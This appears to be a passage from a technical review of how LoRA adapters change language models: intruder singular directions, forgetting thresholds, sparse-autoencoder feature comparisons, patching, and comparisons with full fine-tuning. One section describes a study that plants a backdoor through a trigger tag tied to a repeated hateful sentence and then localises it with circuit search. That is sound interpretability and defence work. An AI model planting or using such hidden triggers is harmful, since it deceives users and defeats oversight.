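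At t = 1.5, for example, the new singular value is about 2.17. It exceeds the old maximum even though the added direction is weaker than the strongest old channel, because the new singular vectors combine the added direction with some of what the matrix already did. The squared cosine between u and the new output direction is 1 − 1/t². It is 0.17 at t = 1.1, just above the threshold, where the new singular vector is still mostly a mix of old directions, and it rises to 0.56 at t = 1.5 and 0.75 at t = 2.

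The threshold comes from an average over the old singular values σᵢ:

φ(z) = (1/n) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²).

For a square matrix, a new singular value appears above all the old ones at the z where φ(z) = 1/t. Each old singular value contributes more to φ the closer it is to z, so above the old range, φ is largest at the edge and falls as z increases. The equation therefore has a solution there only if 1/t is less than φ at the edge. For the random matrix, the edge is at 2 and φ(2) = 1, so t must exceed 1.

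### The threshold for a trained layer

The singular values of real weight matrices are much less regular, but one can measure them and compute the same average. Xie and Alanwar do this for each pretrained matrix. They assume that the update's strongest direction is in generic position, meaning that it is no more closely related to the matrix's own singular vectors than a random direction would be. They then predict that an intruder appears when the finished update is multiplied by

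s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA)).

Here σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the product BA, and γ is the scaling factor α/r, so the denominator is the update strength. The numerator θ̄ is the critical strength for this particular matrix, which corresponds to the 1 in the random case. If s* is above 1, the update is too weak to create an intruder as trained. If it is below 1, the layer should already have one. (Luong and Chen's scaling threshold for overriding a backdoor concerns the model's output scores and is unrelated.)

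Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an adapter has rank 16 and α = 32, so γ = 2. If the largest singular value of BA is 0.6, the update strength is 1.2. In a layer with θ̄ = 1.8, s* is 1.5, so an intruder would appear only if the update were 50% stronger. In another layer with the same update strength but θ̄ = 0.9, s* is 0.75, so the intruder should already be there.

The critical strength depends only on the pretrained matrix:

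θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀), where D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z].

The average φ is now taken over the measured singular values, c is the matrix's shorter side divided by its longer one, and z₀ is a point slightly above the largest singular value. For a square matrix, c = 1 and θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀).

The researcher has to choose z₀, because φ grows without limit as z approaches the largest singular value. When Xie and Alanwar moved z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above that value, θ̄ changed by a median factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of their seven models and by more in the other two. They had decided beforehand to accept a factor of up to 10. Still, the choice of z₀ can change a prediction by about as much as the error their main test allows.

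### How well the predictions fit

For that test, they trained 18 adapters on seven models, including one without attention. They multiplied each finished update by a range of factors and recorded the first factor at which an intruder appeared in each matrix. In 82% of the 9,840 layer scans, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the observed one.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because thresholds within one adapter are often similar. Using the adapter's median observed threshold as the prediction for every layer was right within a factor of two 83% of the time, although this requires running the scans first. The older condition, which uses the largest singular value in place of θ̄, was right 71% of the time and ranked the layers slightly better than the new formula (Spearman correlation of 0.72 against 0.66).

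Part of the problem is where the formula places the edge. Suppose the random matrix also has a channel of strength 5, far above the others. A new direction would need a strength of about 4.8 to rise above that channel. But a new direction of strength 3 already separates from the main range and appears at 3.3, ranking second. The search for intruders covers the top ten directions, so it would count this one.

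Xie and Alanwar had also planned a version that ignores isolated strong channels, and its correlation with the observed thresholds averaged 0.90. The geometric mean of the two versions was within a factor of two of the observed threshold for 98% of layers. They chose this combination after seeing the results for their own adapters, but it was also right 99.7% of the time on six adapters that other people had trained, which is much better evidence for the theory than the original test.

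Using the main version of the formula, they also found that intruders in real adapters appear below the predicted threshold. The prediction was typically too high by a factor of 1.2 for Qwen and Mistral and 1.5 for Llama and OLMo-2, and it was too high in 22 of 24 adapters. Two corrections account for most of this gap. The median ratio of observed to predicted threshold was 0.80. It rose to 0.90 when the researchers measured how the update's strongest direction overlaps with the pretrained ones, instead of assuming a random position. It reached 0.95 when they allowed any of the adapter's directions to cross the threshold first.

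So trained directions are somewhat better at producing intruders than random directions of the same strength, but the size of this effect is uncertain because it depends on the choice of edge. When the formula ignores isolated strong channels, the median ratio is 1.5, and the intruders appear later than predicted.

### Why full fine-tuning stays below the threshold

Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data for the same number of steps. The updates used roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama, by a count that gives little weight to weak directions. Outside the main pretrained directions, the strongest part of the update had a median strength of 0.5% of θ̄ in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama. These medians are 100 to 200 times too small to create an intruder, and the update was below the threshold in all 420 matrices.

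They attribute the difference from LoRA to dispersal. If an update with a fixed Frobenius norm uses k directions equally, its strength in each is only norm/√k. Dispersal probably explains only part of the difference. Spreading an update over 345 directions weakens its strongest direction by a factor of at most √345, or about 19, compared with putting everything into one, but one of the Llama LoRA adapters reached 57% of its median observed threshold, roughly 70 times the figure for full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned model must also have changed less in total, or had more of its update along the main pretrained directions, which this measurement excludes.

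An update of rank r must have at least 1/√r of its Frobenius norm in one direction, which is a quarter at rank 16 and a sixteenth at rank 256. Low rank therefore forces some concentration, but the total size of the update can vary far more than this minimum share does.

### Equal updates in different positions

Xie and Alanwar built artificial updates for about 24 of Qwen's matrices to test concentration and position separately. Each update's Frobenius norm was twice its matrix's critical strength, so an update with a single direction in generic position should produce an intruder when scaled to half its full size (s = 0.5).

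| Distribution of strength | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Generic | Intruder in every matrix, typically at s = 0.50 |
| 16 equal directions | Generic | Intruder at about three times that size |
| One direction | Along the strongest pretrained directions | No intruder at any size tested |
| Several directions | Along the strongest pretrained directions | No intruder at any size tested |
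| One direction | Along weaker pretrained directions | New strong singular value at about s = 0.50, but never an intruder |

With 16 equal directions, each has a quarter of the strength, so one would expect the intruder to take four times as long to appear. It appeared a little sooner than that because any of the 16 could be the first to cross.

These results show that an update creates an intruder only if it is strong enough in a direction that the pretrained matrix doesn't already use as a channel. Low rank alone is not sufficient, because a rank-one update along an existing channel can be arbitrarily strong without creating an intruder.

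The formula predicts when a singular value will separate, and one also separates in the last row. The formula predicts intruders only because it assumes a generic direction.

### Does crossing the threshold cause forgetting?

If intruders are especially damaging, a change of a given size should do more harm in layers above their thresholds than in layers below them. Xie and Alanwar tested this with the rank-256 Mistral adapter by strengthening the update either only in layers that would cross their predicted thresholds or only in the others, keeping the total Frobenius norm the same in both cases.

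They measured the damage as perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the layers above threshold, but only to 39 when they strengthened the others.

The contrast is real, but perplexity exaggerates it because it grows exponentially with the loss. The loss itself rises by about 7.6 in the first case and 2.1 in the second, a ratio of 3.6. Both models are also badly damaged. In Qwen and Llama, perplexity rose only about 1.5 times as much in the layers above threshold as in the other layers. The layers above threshold may also be more sensitive to any change, and matching the total size of the update doesn't rule that out.

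Xie and Alanwar used these thresholds to reduce α layer by layer, which cut Mistral's forgetting by 62%. They capped α in each layer so that the final update strength would be about 70% of θ̄. Since the final strength isn't known before training, they estimated it from an earlier run.

| Training | Rise in perplexity | Mathematics problems correct | HellaSwag (62.6% before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
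| Standard | 4.71 | 64.6% | 53.4% |
| Strength cap | 1.77 | 66.0–68.4% | 57.8–58.5% |
| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 68.8% | 59.0% |

The mathematics scores come from 500 problems and don't differ reliably. The cap had only a 16% advantage in perplexity over lowering α equally in every layer, and no clear advantage in accuracy, so there is little reason to adjust each layer to its own threshold.

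The thresholds could still help someone decide whether a weaker update is worth trying. The update strength of Mistral's standard adapter was about 1.5 times its median threshold, while Qwen's was less than half its own. Halving Qwen's learning rate reduced its rise in perplexity from 0.35 to 0.14, a small gain in absolute terms, and left its accuracy about the same.

But when the updates to Qwen's layers were strengthened towards their thresholds, perplexity rose by 0.99 instead of 0.35. Some layers may have crossed their thresholds early, or forgetting may grow with update strength well before any intruder appears.

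An experiment with random updates supports the second possibility. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, added random matrices of ranks 4 to 256 to Qwen3-0.6B and measured the loss on general text. The loss depended on the Frobenius norm of the added matrix, with no visible effect of rank. At equal norm, the strongest direction of a rank-4 random matrix is several times as strong as that of a rank-256 one, so it should create intruders much sooner. Koubbi and colleagues didn't count intruders, but if crossing the threshold did much extra harm by itself, the low-rank matrices should have raised the loss more.

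For trained adapters, forgetting did vary with rank. One suspected reason is that training favours directions in which the pretrained model is easy to disturb, which random matrices would hit only by chance. If so, an update's position would matter for forgetting, largely regardless of whether its directions are new.

### Strong updates along old directions

Koubbi and colleagues also report that trained adapters align with a dominant pretrained direction, which seems to conflict with the idea that LoRA adds new ones. They took the strongest input direction of each pretrained value matrix and measured how much of it lies in the space of inputs the adapter responds to. They scaled the result so that a random adapter of the same rank scores 1 on average. The trained adapters scored above 1, and at ranks 8 and 32 the alignment increased during training.

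A score well above 1 can still mean a small overlap. If a matrix has 1,024 inputs and the adapter has rank 8, a random adapter captures 8/1,024 of the direction's squared length, or 0.8%. An adapter with a score of 5 captures about 4%, so it can be more aligned than a random one and still have its strongest direction almost entirely elsewhere.

The alignment also concerns input directions, but the usual search for intruders examines output directions. An update can respond to a familiar input direction and write to an unfamiliar output direction. If its input and output directions both match the same pretrained channel, the update changes the strength of that channel and creates no intruder, as in the artificial updates along the strongest pretrained directions.

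How aligned a LoRA update appears to be with the original weights also depends on what it is compared with. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports preliminary measurements in which LoRA updates overlapped slightly less with the original weights than full fine-tuning updates did. This is compatible with the findings of Koubbi and colleagues, since a LoRA update can be more aligned than a random update but less aligned than one from full fine-tuning.

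A layer without intruders may therefore have a weak update, a dispersed one, or a strong one along old channels.

### Strength in the weights and effect on real inputs

Whether an update crosses the threshold depends only on the singular values of the pretrained matrix and the strength of the update, not on what the layer does. Two layers with the same singular values have the same critical strength, even if one is used to track objects in boxes and the other to make verbs agree with their subjects. Staying below the threshold also doesn't guarantee that the old directions stay where they were. A classical theorem guarantees this when the update strength is less than half the gap between the main singular values and the rest, but Xie and Alanwar found that none of their 9,840 layer scans met this condition.

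The formula also ignores how much real text activates a direction. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this by multiplying the squared strength of each direction by the average squared size of the input along it, and calls the result functional energy. A direction of strength 2 with an average squared input of 0.01 has an energy of 0.04. A direction of strength 0.5 with an average squared input of 1 has an energy of 0.25, so it changes the layer's output more despite being four times weaker.

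Tian and colleagues applied this measure to 18 rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. About two of the 16 directions typically accounted for most of the energy. They then made the strengths of the directions within each update more equal, without changing the directions or the sum of the strengths. The average shortfall from the original model on other tasks fell from 2.71 to 0.34 percentage points, and accuracy on the adapters' own tasks rose from 68.0% to 72.1%.

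Most of the benefit of evening out the strengths came from weakening the update rather than from making it less concentrated. Evening them out had cut the total functional energy by about 90%. When the researchers instead reached the same energy by shrinking all the directions in each matrix by the same factor, which left the update as concentrated as before, accuracy on the adapters' own tasks rose to 72.7%, and the shortfall elsewhere was only 0.18 points larger than with the even strengths.

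Matching the Frobenius norm instead of the energy worked less well. Accuracy on the adapters' own tasks was 1.4 points lower than with even strengths, presumably because the norm ignores the inputs. But functional energy measures only how much a direction changes a layer's output, so a high value could come from a new skill, interference with an old one, or a change that later layers mostly ignore.

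## Whether a new direction in the weights is a new mechanism

An intruder dimension is new only relative to one pretrained weight matrix. This does not guarantee that it changes activations on real text in a way the pretrained model never produced, or that later layers use that change to compute the output differently. The model has a new mechanism only if both happen.

A direction can be new in the weights but not in the activations. If real text never activates an update's input direction, the update has no effect. The search for intruders also examines one matrix at a time, but all layers write to the same residual stream. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 layers, 84 matrices write to this stream, two per layer. If training makes one of them write along a direction that another already uses, the direction can count as an intruder even though later layers already received it before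 training.

New activations don't imply a new computation either. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, later layers read only the first, and the adapter changes an activation from (2, 0) to (2, 3). If the second coordinate was always zero in the original model, the activation is new, but the output is the same. Later layers may also read the change but process it as they did before. Prakash and colleagues copied head outputs from fine-tuned models into the original model. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on a statement's position considerably improved the original model's answers about boxes. Its later heads could therefore use better position information without a new mechanism.

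Conversely, a mechanism can change without any new direction. The update that turned diag(5, 3) into diag(0, 3) only removes a channel, but the model may then have to perform the same task in a different way.

### Looking for new features with a sparse autoencoder

Models seem to represent many more concepts than their activations have dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few of these directions at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the directions. It takes an activation h and computes

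z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c),  ĥ = W_dec z + b.

W_enc and the offsets b and c turn the activation into a long list z of feature strengths, and W_dec rebuilds the activation from z. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form a dictionary. Google DeepMind has published such dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B as Gemma Scope. The ones used here have 16,384 features for activations of 3,584 numbers.

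In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, the independent researcher K (2026) used Gemma Scope to look for features that LoRA creates. K trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 10,000 instructions with answers, then recorded at six depths how each tuned model's activations differed from the original's on the same text. K trained a new autoencoder on each of the 24 sets of differences and matched each new feature to the closest Gemma Scope feature. The average cosine similarity of these matches was about 0.071. K also compared the space spanned by the 256 main directions of each new autoencoder's features with the corresponding space for Gemma Scope. The two spaces were about 74 degrees apart on average.

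K concluded that adapters use features that are geometrically separate from the base model's, and warned that safety audits based on the original dictionaries could miss them. But both figures are close to what random directions would give.

The chance value of the best match among 16,384 pairs is between 0.066 and 0.067. K took it to be about zero, which is correct only for a single pair of random vectors. In n dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.0167 for n = 3,584. The highest of 16,384 such values is on average about 3.97 standard deviations above zero, or 3.97 × 0.0167.

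The average squared cosine between two random 256-dimensional subspaces is 256/3,584, or 0.071. This corresponds to a cosine of 0.27 and an angle of 74.5 degrees. The average angle is slightly larger, about 77 degrees.

| Measure | K's result | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Average best match | 0.070–0.071 | 0.066 |
| Median best match | 0.066–0.067 | 0.066 |
| Average angle between subspaces | 73.7° | 77° |
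| Share of angles above 70° | 66% | 75% |

The typical new feature is thus about as similar to the Gemma Scope features as a random direction is, and the subspaces are slightly closer together than random ones. These two measures can't distinguish a truly new feature from one that the autoencoder never learned properly. Both would score at chance level, the second because its direction starts out random. The clearest departure from chance suggests that some of the features are old. Between 0.2% and 0.6% of the new features, or several dozen per dictionary, had a match above 0.3, and random directions would produce none.

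K acknowledges the lack of a baseline comparing the features of two autoencoders trained separately on the base model. If those features also matched poorly, the low similarity would come from the method, not LoRA.

K's other evidence is that Gemma Scope reconstructs the differences badly. Its error was 1.1 to 2.5 times as large as the differences, while the new autoencoders had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on held-out text. But Gemma Scope was trained to reconstruct whole activations, and it can only add its features in positive amounts. If an adapter reduces an old feature's strength from 5 to 2, the difference is −3 times that feature's direction, which Gemma Scope can't express with that feature even though it is in the dictionary. Gemma Scope also adds the offset b to every output, so it will generally get even a difference of zero wrong. A fairer test would give it the tuned model's full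 activations and check whether its error is higher than on the original model's.

K also measured how similarly the base activations and the differences arrange the same texts. In layer 18, this similarity was only 0.05 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, an adapter could also produce a similarity this low by switching on an old feature for texts where it used to be off, and the differences would then lie exactly along an old direction.

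The tuned models also gave the same outputs as the original on K's test prompts, so K could not test whether any of the features had a causal role.

### What the frozen layers add

K describes the activation difference as BAx, the adapter's own output. Apart from the scaling factor, this is correct for a single adapted matrix with a fixed input. But K recorded activations after whole layers, by which point the frozen parts of the network had processed earlier changes.

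Let F be a layer with its pretrained weights and F′ the same layer with its adapter. If h is the activation entering the layer in the original model, and δ is the change that earlier layers have made to it, the difference after the layer is

F′(h + δ) − F(h) = [F(h + δ) − F(h)] + [F′(h + δ) − F(h + δ)].

The first bracket contains no adapter and is the frozen layer's response to earlier changes. The second is the effect of this layer's adapter, which isn't simply BAx, because K's adapters sit inside the attention heads and the frozen MLP then processes attention's output.

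The differences grew about 18-fold between layers 5 and 38, which K attributes to the adapter's influence increasing with depth. Much of this growth could come from the first bracket. The same effect explains how a rank-4 adapter can produce differences that vary in every dimension, because the rank limits the change to each matrix but not the combined result after many nonlinear layers. A feature found in these differences may therefore be a frozen layer's ordinary output for an unusual input.

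### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching measures how much a component contributes to an answer. Suppose one prompt puts an apple in Box F and asks what Box F contains, and a second prompt uses different boxes and objects and asks a different question. The experimenter runs the model on both and stores the output of each attention head. The experimenter then runs the first prompt again, replaces one head's output with that head's stored output from the second prompt, and lets the model recompute everything that follows. If the probability of "apple" falls from 0.80 to 0.20, the relative change is (0.20 − 0.80)/0.80 = −0.75, so the head contributes a lot to the answer.

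This result covers every route from the head to the answer, while path patching isolates one. The experimenter passes the replaced output only to a chosen receiver, such as one later head, and the other components still receive the original. The experimenter then measures how the resulting change in the receiver's output affects the answer.

Prakash and colleagues used path patching to build their circuit backwards. They first found the heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on through four groups. This gave 90 heads, and they dropped the 18 that contributed least, leaving 72. Path patching also let them distinguish heads that influence which positions a later head attends to from heads that influence what it copies from those positions.

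Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, also call their method path patching, but they intervene on whole attention and MLP blocks, which is closer to activation patching. They trained rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, using four instruction datasets in English, Chinese and code. They then disturbed one block at a time and measured how much the probability of the tuned model's most likely next token changed. Although the MLP blocks had no adapters, they accounted for 58.4% of the total effect, and attention blocks accounted for 41.6%.

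This alone doesn't establish that the adapters work through the MLPs, because disabling an MLP would also harm the original model. Zuo and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they stored a block's output with the adapter off and inserted it into a run with the adapter on. This removes only the change that passes through that block. On the three datasets they report, MLP blocks accounted for 62% to 64% of the effect. By this measure, most of the adapter's influence passes through weights that training didn't change, and BAx doesn't include that part.

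The study compares the tuned model with the original, but only at the level of blocks and layers. Without an adapter, the MLP share was 56% to 60%. This figure must come from a different intervention, since inserting adapter-off outputs would change nothing in a model without an adapter. Across five types of adapter, the ranking of layers by importance correlated with the original model's ranking at 0.63 to 0.89, so much of the importance profile existed before the adapters were trained. But a tuned model can depend on the same layers and still compute something different in them, and Zuo and colleagues did not look for the original model's circuit for any particular task.

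They also used the original model's ranking to decide where to put adapters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank-16 adapters in the 8 most important of 28 layers averaged 59.1% on commonsense questions, compared with 56.9% for adapters in every layer. This fits the idea that LoRA works best by modifying computations that already matter, but the advantage nearly disappeared in models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters.

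### Circuits inside the adapter

Researchers can also search for circuits inside an adapter. Masiak and colleagues designed TopKLoRA, the variant that uses only a few of an adapter's r internal channels for each token, to make such circuits small. They trained models on 10,000 ordinary instructions with a harmless tag, plus 500 copies with a trigger tag. The answer to every copy was the same hateful sentence, repeated ten times.

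They ranked the channels by their estimated contribution to this backdoor and tested longer and longer portions of the ranking on 1,000 new prompts. A set of channels passed if removing it always stopped the backdoor (necessity) and if the backdoor worked as often without the rest of the adapter, within two standard errors (sufficiency).

In Gemma-2-2b, with adapters in nine layers, the smallest set that passed contained a median of 7.4% of the channels for TopKLoRA and 69.4% for ordinary LoRA of the same rank. Removing that set preserved 98% of the improvement in following instructions for TopKLoRA and 28% for ordinary LoRA. Removing an equally large random set from a TopKLoRA adapter left the backdoor working, so the effect depends on which channels are removed.

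The comparison of sizes may overstate how spread out ordinary LoRA is. Different pairs of B and A can produce the same update, so the channels of an ordinary adapter are arbitrary. A backdoor that uses one direction could appear in all 64 channels of a matrix. The low retention after removal has the same limitation, because it also depends on which channels the search had to remove.

Masiak and colleagues also checked their search on backdoors whose location they knew. They controlled the location by letting the triggered examples change only some of the channels in each matrix. When they planted the backdoor in 8 of every 64 channels, a median of 98% of the circuit they found lay in the planted channels, compared with 12.5% by chance.

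In each of 11 adapters in this experiment, the researchers found a set of only planted channels that passed both tests. But keeping all the planted channels worked in only two of the 11, because some of them suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is off. Several different sets can pass in the same adapter, so passing both tests doesn't make a set the only correct description of the mechanism.

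The entire base model keeps running throughout these tests, so "sufficient" means sufficient together with all the frozen weights. Channels in the query, key and value matrices can only act through frozen attention, and the pretrained model can presumably already repeat a sentence, so the adapter may only need to activate that ability. Masiak and colleagues largely leave the base model's contribution unexamined. They couldn't have compared the backdoor with an original circuit for the same task, because the original model had no backdoor, but they could have tested whether the frozen heads the backdoor depends on served another function before training.

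In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) use "circuit" to mean a set of individual entries in B. They freeze A at its random starting values and train only a chosen number of these entries. Before training, the gradient for each entry measures how changing that entry would affect the pretrained model's loss.

They score an entry either by the size of its average gradient over a few dozen examples or by its average squared gradient. An entry with gradients of +2 and −2 gets 0 on the first score and 4 on the second. An entry with gradients of +1 and +1 gets 1 on both. The first score therefore favours entries whose gradients consistently have the same sign.

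The choice of entries mattered greatly in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-1.5B initially solved 9.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training the 10,000 entries with the highest average gradients raised this to 64.2%, slightly more than training a full adapter (62.8%), while training 10,000 random entries raised it to only 9.8%. When the same model was trained on example answers to general instructions, training 50,000 random entries worked almost as well as training selected ones.

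Sehanobish and Lovering attribute this to how consistent the gradients are. On mathematics problems, the average cosine similarity between gradients at different steps was 0.76 for learning from examples and 0.04 for reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, changes to most entries largely cancel out, and only entries with a consistent gradient move far.

So the scores identify entries that can learn, but not what those entries compute. In a further test, the researchers took fully trained ordinary adapters and set entries of B to zero, either in order of squared-gradient score or at random. Accuracy fell faster when they removed entries by score, in all four combinations of model and dataset. The largest drop they report is 12.2 percentage points, for an adapter that had added 21.6 points.

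Single entries are poor candidates for parts of a mechanism because the selected set depends on the random values in A. Across random starts, the selected entries stayed in the same types of matrix and the same layers, with 70% to 98% of them in the first five layers. Yet the predictions decoded from intermediate activations changed most in the later layers, which also suggests that frozen layers carry early changes forward. Sehanobish and Lovering did not compare any of these sets with a circuit in the original model.

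### Following one circuit through training

To find out whether a pretrained mechanism survives, one has to identify it before training and then test the same components afterwards:

1. Choose a task that the pretrained model does well, and find its circuit with path patching.
2. On new prompts, confirm that the circuit is sufficient, by replacing the output of every other head with its average, and necessary, by doing the same to the circuit's own heads.
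3. Fix the list of heads and train the adapter.
4. Repeat both tests in the tuned model without searching again.
5. Patch in the heads' outputs from other prompts to check whether they still carry the same information.

The first step is to exclude tasks the model can't do before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found circuits in the pretrained Pythia model that reproduced more than 80% of its performance on most arithmetic tasks, even though the model got most of the answers wrong. Such a circuit may faithfully describe how the model fails, but there is no working mechanism to track during fine-tuning.

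If the tuned model still does the task, the two tests have four possible outcomes:

| Old circuit works alone | Model fails without it | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The mechanism is preserved |
| Yes | No | The mechanism works, but a second route has appeared |
| No | Yes | The old parts are still needed, but now depend on others |
| No | No | Another route does the job |

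The fifth step matters even in the first row, because the same heads could do the task in a new way. Random sets of the same number of heads provide a baseline. Repeating the tests after brief training on ordinary text would also help, because any further training may shift a circuit somewhat.

Prakash and colleagues carried out the sufficiency test and checked the heads' roles. In the LoRA model, the original 72 heads alone answered 73% of the questions correctly, more than the entire original model had. In Vicuna, a version of the original model fine-tuned on chatbot conversations, the heads alone reached 65%, compared with 67% for the full model. These figures don't establish that the tuned models still need the original heads, because the hundred or so heads that arithmetic training added to the circuit might be able to answer the questions without them.

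*Circuit Condensation*, a later paper, shows why sufficiency alone isn't enough. The model has to continue a sentence like "When Ann and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the bag to" with "Ann". After rank-16 training, a circuit could do this task without 9 of the 26 heads that earlier researchers had mapped. Switching off those nine in the tuned model, both by themselves and together with the other 17, would help show whether they have stopped contributing or still work as backups.

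Wang and colleagues searched for a new circuit at each stage of training, so they did not test whether the old one still worked. Their measure of change adds up the differences between successive stages. If a connection falls just below the cutoff at one stage and returns at the next, the measure counts two changes, even though the circuit ends up as it began. We therefore can't tell from the fast turnover of connections they report how much of the original circuit was left at the end.

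The before-and-after test could also link a mechanism to a particular direction in the weights. An old circuit might no longer work well alone after training. If shrinking the model's intruders restored it, and an equally large reduction elsewhere in the update did not, the intruders would be interfering with it. If shrinking them removed the newly trained ability and left the old circuit unchanged, they would more likely belong to a separate mechanism.

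## Whether LoRA and full fine-tuning with equal scores behave alike

Testing a circuit before and after training requires a known circuit and a lot of patching. It is much easier to train one copy of a model with LoRA and another with full fine-tuning, then compare them on tasks outside the training data. If they do equally well on the task they were trained on but differently on the others, the two methods must have changed the model in different ways.

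Most later comparisons start from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), in which Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using either about 100,000 question-answer pairs or up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. They measured learning by the share of programming or school mathematics problems the model solved, and forgetting by the drop in its average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

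After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the programming problems, and the model with a rank-256 adapter solved 22.4%. On the other tests, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% and the LoRA model 61.7%. When trained on raw mathematical text, the rank-256 LoRA model again learned less (20.3% against 29.3%), but it forgot nearly as much as the fully fine-tuned model.

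A model that changes less will generally learn less and forget less, so LoRA might have forgotten less on code only because it had learned less. To check this, Biderman and colleagues plotted forgetting against learning. When trained on code questions and answers, a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning (49.8% against 49.7%) and still forgot less, while adapters of rank 16 and 64 never learned enough for a comparison. With mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

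The code models also differed in how varied their answers to the programming problems were. Biderman and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each problem and counted the distinct ones. The fully fine-tuned model gave the fewest, the original model gave the most, and the LoRA model was in between.

### Matching the task scores

Shuttleworth and colleagues tried to match how much the two methods learned by training RoBERTa-base to about the same accuracy with each. Every adapter came within about one percentage point of full fine-tuning on four of the six classification tasks, but some were 3 to 4 points behind on the two commonsense tasks. Full fine-tuning raised the loss on pretraining text more than LoRA did on all six tasks, so LoRA's advantage doesn't simply come from learning less.

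However, the result can reverse at high learning rates. When the researchers varied the learning rate of a rank-8 adapter, the models reached similar accuracy but forgot more at higher rates. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. They used only one learning rate for full fine-tuning, so varying it could also have changed the comparison.

The scaling constant α had a similar effect. With α fixed at 8 instead of twice the rank, the high-rank adapters forgot much more at about the same task accuracy. This is surprising at first, because the lower α reduces the factor α/r at rank 64 from 2 to 1/8, and a weaker update should do less harm.

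An analysis in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), written by John Schulman and others at that AI company, suggests an explanation. With Adam, the usual optimiser, two quantities determine how an adapter of a given rank learns:

- α × (starting size of A) × (learning rate of B), which sets the size of the first updates
- (starting size of A) / (learning rate of A), which sets how many steps A needs to move far from its random start

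If Shuttleworth and colleagues kept the product of α and the learning rate the same when they set α to 8, the learning rate at rank 64 was 0.0003 instead of about 0.00002. The first quantity is then unchanged, but the second is 16 times smaller, so A leaves its random start 16 times as fast. That would let A and B concentrate on the same few directions sooner, which would fit the low effective rank of the updates with α at 8 and the finding that freezing A sharply reduces the number of intruders.

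Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each, varying only the learning rate. Among models with the same training loss, those trained at higher rates did worse on six general tasks. If forgetting depends this much on the learning rate, comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning at one rate each is not enough, even when their accuracies match.

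Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, therefore varied the learning rate for both methods and evaluated intermediate checkpoints. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. When they compared the methods only at the learning rate where each learned best, LoRA forgot less, as Biderman and colleagues had found. So part of LoRA's apparent advantage comes from choosing learning rates without considering forgetting. But Liu and colleagues tested this on the small GPT-2 model and on Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics, where full fine-tuning had already had the better trade-off.

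A study of image classification doesn't fit their conclusion as well. CLIP is a model that matches images with text and can sort images into categories it was never specifically trained on. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the two methods after training on satellite photographs:

| Method | Accuracy on satellite photographs | Share of original accuracy kept on an unrelated image test |
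|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.2% | 41.2% |
| LoRA | 95.2% | 86.4% |

Higher learning rates also increased forgetting in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, but even at the lowest of the four rates tested, full fine-tuning kept only 55.0% of the original accuracy. An even lower rate might close the gap, but the model would still have to learn the new task at that rate.

Low rank doesn't guarantee little forgetting either. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared six adapter methods, chose a learning rate for each and trained every model three times. PiSSA, which starts its adapter from the strongest directions in the pretrained weights, did about as well as LoRA when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on code, with a score 3.5 points higher on one programming test and 0.9 points lower on another. But it raised the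 loss on general text about four times as much (0.043 against 0.011).

Their review of 64 papers on such methods is also a reason to be careful with published comparisons. Only seven documented choosing from at least three learning rates for both the new method and its main rival, using separate validation data.

### Six tasks in a row

LoRA lost its advantage when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the six tasks one after another. The model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then to recognise duplicate questions, then to classify sentiment. Two commonsense tasks and a fact-checking task followed. After each task, the researchers merged the adapter into the weights and began the next task with a new adapter.

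They tested the model on all six tasks after each stage. For each test, they retrained the classification head, the small final part that turns the model's internal vector into a label. A low score therefore means that the internal vectors no longer hold the necessary information in a form that a new head can easily learn to use, not just that the old head no longer fits.

LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task just after training on it. As the models were trained on more tasks, LoRA at every rank lost accuracy on the earlier ones faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks lost the most.

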